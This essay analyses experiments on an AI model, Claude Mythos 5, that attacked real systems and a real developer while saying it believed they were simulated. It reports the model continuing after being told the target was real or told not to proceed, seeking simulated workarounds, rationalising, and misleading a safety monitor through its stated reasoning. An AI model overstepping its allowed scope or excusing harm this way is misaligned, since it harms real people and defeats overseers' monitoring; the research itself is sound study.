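The gap between evidence and stated belief was much wider with Claude Mythos 5. Separate copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems. In the original reasoning, Mythos 5 clearly labelled evidence as real about 1% of the time (three cases). It attributed the evidence to the simulation 72% of the time and did not address whether it was real in the other 27%.

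Part of this gap has an innocent explanation. Anthropic asked the copies whether the evidence looked real, but nobody had asked the original. The original had also been told in its instructions that there was no internet access, a good reason to start out sceptical. Suppose it began with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each observation was twice as likely if the systems were real. Ten independent observations would multiply the odds that they were real by 2^10, or 1,024, making them about even. But the observations were not independent, because one very thorough simulation could have produced them all. Mythos 5 could therefore reasonably keep believing it was in a simulation for longer than this calculation suggests. However, it never properly tested whether the internet was real, and the possibility of such a simulation was a reason to do so.

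Its stated belief also changed in ways that the evidence doesn't explain. Anthropic paused the transcript at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Around the point where it committed to its plan, the model said yes nearly 90% of the time. Later it almost never did, but the rate rose again to about 40% after the software summarized the conversation a second time to save space. The weights were the same throughout, so the belief, if it was one, depended on the conversation. Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read (27% of answers, compared with 13% normally).

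To test whether the stated belief affected what the model did, Anthropic edited the transcript just before the model committed to its plan and let it continue for five turns. Evidence that the systems were real raised the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted stayed near 45%. In one run, the model noted that the target looked real or was a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless".

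Then Anthropic added a line stating that the system was live, on the public internet and not a replica. The rate of the original action fell to zero, but in 22% of these runs Mythos 5 looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

### Four accounts of Mythos 5

Several explanations could fit this pattern. Mythos 5 may not have cared whether the systems were real. It may have had a graded belief that they were real, and acted as long as the probability it gave this stayed below some threshold. It may have continued mainly because it had already started, which Anthropic calls momentum. Or it may have engaged in motivated reasoning, in which wanting a conclusion to be true makes someone more likely to reach it. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

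| Account | More evidence that the system is real | A plain statement that it is real | A warning after the model has begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Graded belief | No effect until confidence crosses the threshold | Stops | Stops, if the warning is convincing |
| Momentum | Little effect once it has begun | Stops only if the statement is very recent | Much weaker than the same warning beforehand |
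| Motivated reasoning | Explains the evidence away | Stops if it can find no way around the statement | Explains the warning away if it can |

Complete indifference is the easiest explanation to reject. Mythos 5's reasoning includes five remarks that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, but none of those steps was harmful. An indifferent model would have had no reason to stop after the plain statement, and even less reason to look for a simulated substitute.

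The graded account fits the evidence better. In some of the resampled runs, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It acknowledged that they might in 17% of cases after seeing evidence that the setting was real, 10% with no added evidence and 3% after seeing evidence that it was simulated. These figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that the added evidence changed what Mythos 5 remarked on much more than it changed its confidence. The model once put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was proceeding anyway, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

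The steady 45% is hard to reconcile with a version of this account in which confidence affects action gradually, because a rate near one half should then be easy to move. Take Smolin and Wilder's formula with β equal to 1, and suppose the evidence lowered the model's confidence in a simulation from 95% to 70%. The log-odds of acting would fall by about 2.1, and the action rate would drop from 45% to about 9%. So either the model's confidence hardly changed, or doubt stopped the model from acting only when it was nearly certain that the situation was real. The second possibility would not make the model innocent. An actor who fires a gun that he believes is probably a prop is still reckless if he thinks there is a 30% chance that it is loaded.

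### A second incident

Mythos 5 also acted against real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, the model described a real software developer as a simulated character.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, edited the summary from which the model resumed its work, just before it acted. They added up to 16 statements or hints that the developer was a real person unrelated to the test. With about four of these, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it continued in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to proceed, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

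This is hard to reconcile with a graded belief. If the model acted on the confidence its answers reflected, such a large change in that confidence should have changed its behaviour. The explanation could still hold if the model used one estimate when answering and another when working, but it would then need evidence about the second estimate that doesn't come from the model's answers. Other models showed a similar gap, although its size depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the developer was real, the gap was clear in three models, including Mythos 5.

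### Momentum

Momentum would explain why a single line stopped Mythos 5 in one experiment while 16 edits failed in the other. The line was in the latest output the model had read, whereas the edits were in a long summary of work already leading towards the action.

Anthropic tested this by inserting a reminder that only certain systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when it had just read the reminder, 55% of the time after one turn of its own activity, and 40% of the time after three turns. Without a reminder it never stopped. For the second incident, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Anthropic found that the chance that the model would begin fell from 83% to 13% when its notes contained an explicit warning about harm. Once it had begun, it stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and evidence that the people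 were real raised this only to 5%.

The reminder's effect might fade because of the model's own actions or because the reminder is further back in the text. An experimenter could tell these apart by filling the three turns with harmless work on something else. Momentum also can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic tried its evidence of reality at an earlier point, before the model had done anything harmful, and the evidence did not significantly change the model's actions there either.

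### Motivated reasoning

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 probably engaged in a form of motivated reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid, and counted how often models used them when asked whether the developer was real. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the developer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than any other model they compared, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. All the invalid justifications supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated, and that conclusion allowed the model to carry on.

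We would expect a motive to produce errors that all point the same way, but a habit could produce them too. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may lean towards concluding that a situation is simulated whenever they are unsure. An experimenter could separate the two explanations with an exercise that permits action only against real systems. The model's outputs would then start giving reasons to think the systems are real if a motive caused the errors, but would still call them simulated if a habit did.

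Motivated reasoning can be compatible with the July explanation. A man who badly wants to drive home may persuade himself that he is sober. His belief is sincere, and he might have called a taxi without it, but it excuses him less because his wish to drive produced it. Similarly, "Mythos 5 acted because it believed the systems were simulated" could be true even if the model's motivation to finish the task had produced the belief. It would be false if the model would have acted anyway and the talk of simulation only made the action look acceptable.

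Anthropic also ran 150 simulated exercises of this kind with Mythos 5, which took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of them. In those harmful runs, the model never stated in its reasoning that both the systems and the people were real. It may have needed to believe that the systems or the people weren't real before it would act, but the result is equally consistent with this being an excuse that regularly accompanies the action.

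The difference matters for safety because an excuse can mislead both people and software. An Anthropic monitor that uses a language model to check transcripts for dangerous behaviour flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident. When Mythos 5's reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. The stated belief had misled the monitor, and Anthropic itself accepted that belief in July.

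### Weak signs of doubt inside the network

Anthropic also looked for unspoken doubts in the activations of Mythos 5, using two tools. One measures how closely the activations resemble those that usually come before a given word. Where the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, activations associated with words like "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text. The other tool, a natural language autoencoder, describes activations in ordinary sentences. For 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the reasoning referred to a simulation, the autoencoder described something as real, although the nearby text didn't mention that possibility.

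These signs are weak. Natural language autoencoders produce some made-up descriptions, so interpreting the 19% requires knowing how often they describe something as real when the model has no such doubt. Describing a payment page as "real" might also mean only that the page loaded properly.

Anthropic applied the same tool to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated. In 103 of them (4%), the tool's descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that these descriptions may summarise the text rather than reveal a hidden motive, since the model was in fact writing an argument that its situation was simulated and would probably have gone on with the task afterwards. Anthropic does not treat any of this evidence as decisive, and it found no sign in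 the model's reasoning that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading.

### Scoring the July explanation

An interpretationist would judge the belief-in-a-simulation explanation differently for each model. For the internal research model, it predicts that the model would stop once it thought otherwise, and it did. For Opus 4.7, a belief about permission predicts more of the model's behavior than a belief in a simulation does. For Mythos 5, the July attribution predicts the search for a simulated substitute, but not that the model would continue as often as it did after saying that its target might be real. We can predict its behavior better by saying that it wanted to finish and treated systems as simulated unless it had very clear and very recent evidence that they were real.

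On the dispositional reading, Mythos 5 is an in-between believer, much like Geraldine with her son. It spoke of a simulation for hours, but it admitted more in private and stopped when told plainly. The July explanation, which attributed a definite belief to it, is therefore at best half right. The internal research model had more of the dispositions that make up such a belief. When asked what it would do if it knew its target was real, it said in 75% of its answers that it would not proceed, and it usually continued only after arguing that the target was simulated.

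Both of Anthropic's tools read activations without changing them, so they can't show that a state representing the systems as simulated led to the actions. To test this, an experimenter would have to find such a state in Mythos 5 and shift it towards "real" without changing the transcript. If the model then stopped taking those actions, the July explanation would have support it now lacks.

Someone who accepts the purely mechanistic reading would reject the July explanation for all three models, but could still ask which sentences affected the output. The internal research model stopped when its reasoning contained a statement that the situation was real, and continued when it contained the opposite statement. The corresponding claim about Mythos 5 had less support. Its reasoning came to include far more doubt about the simulation, but it acted just as often.
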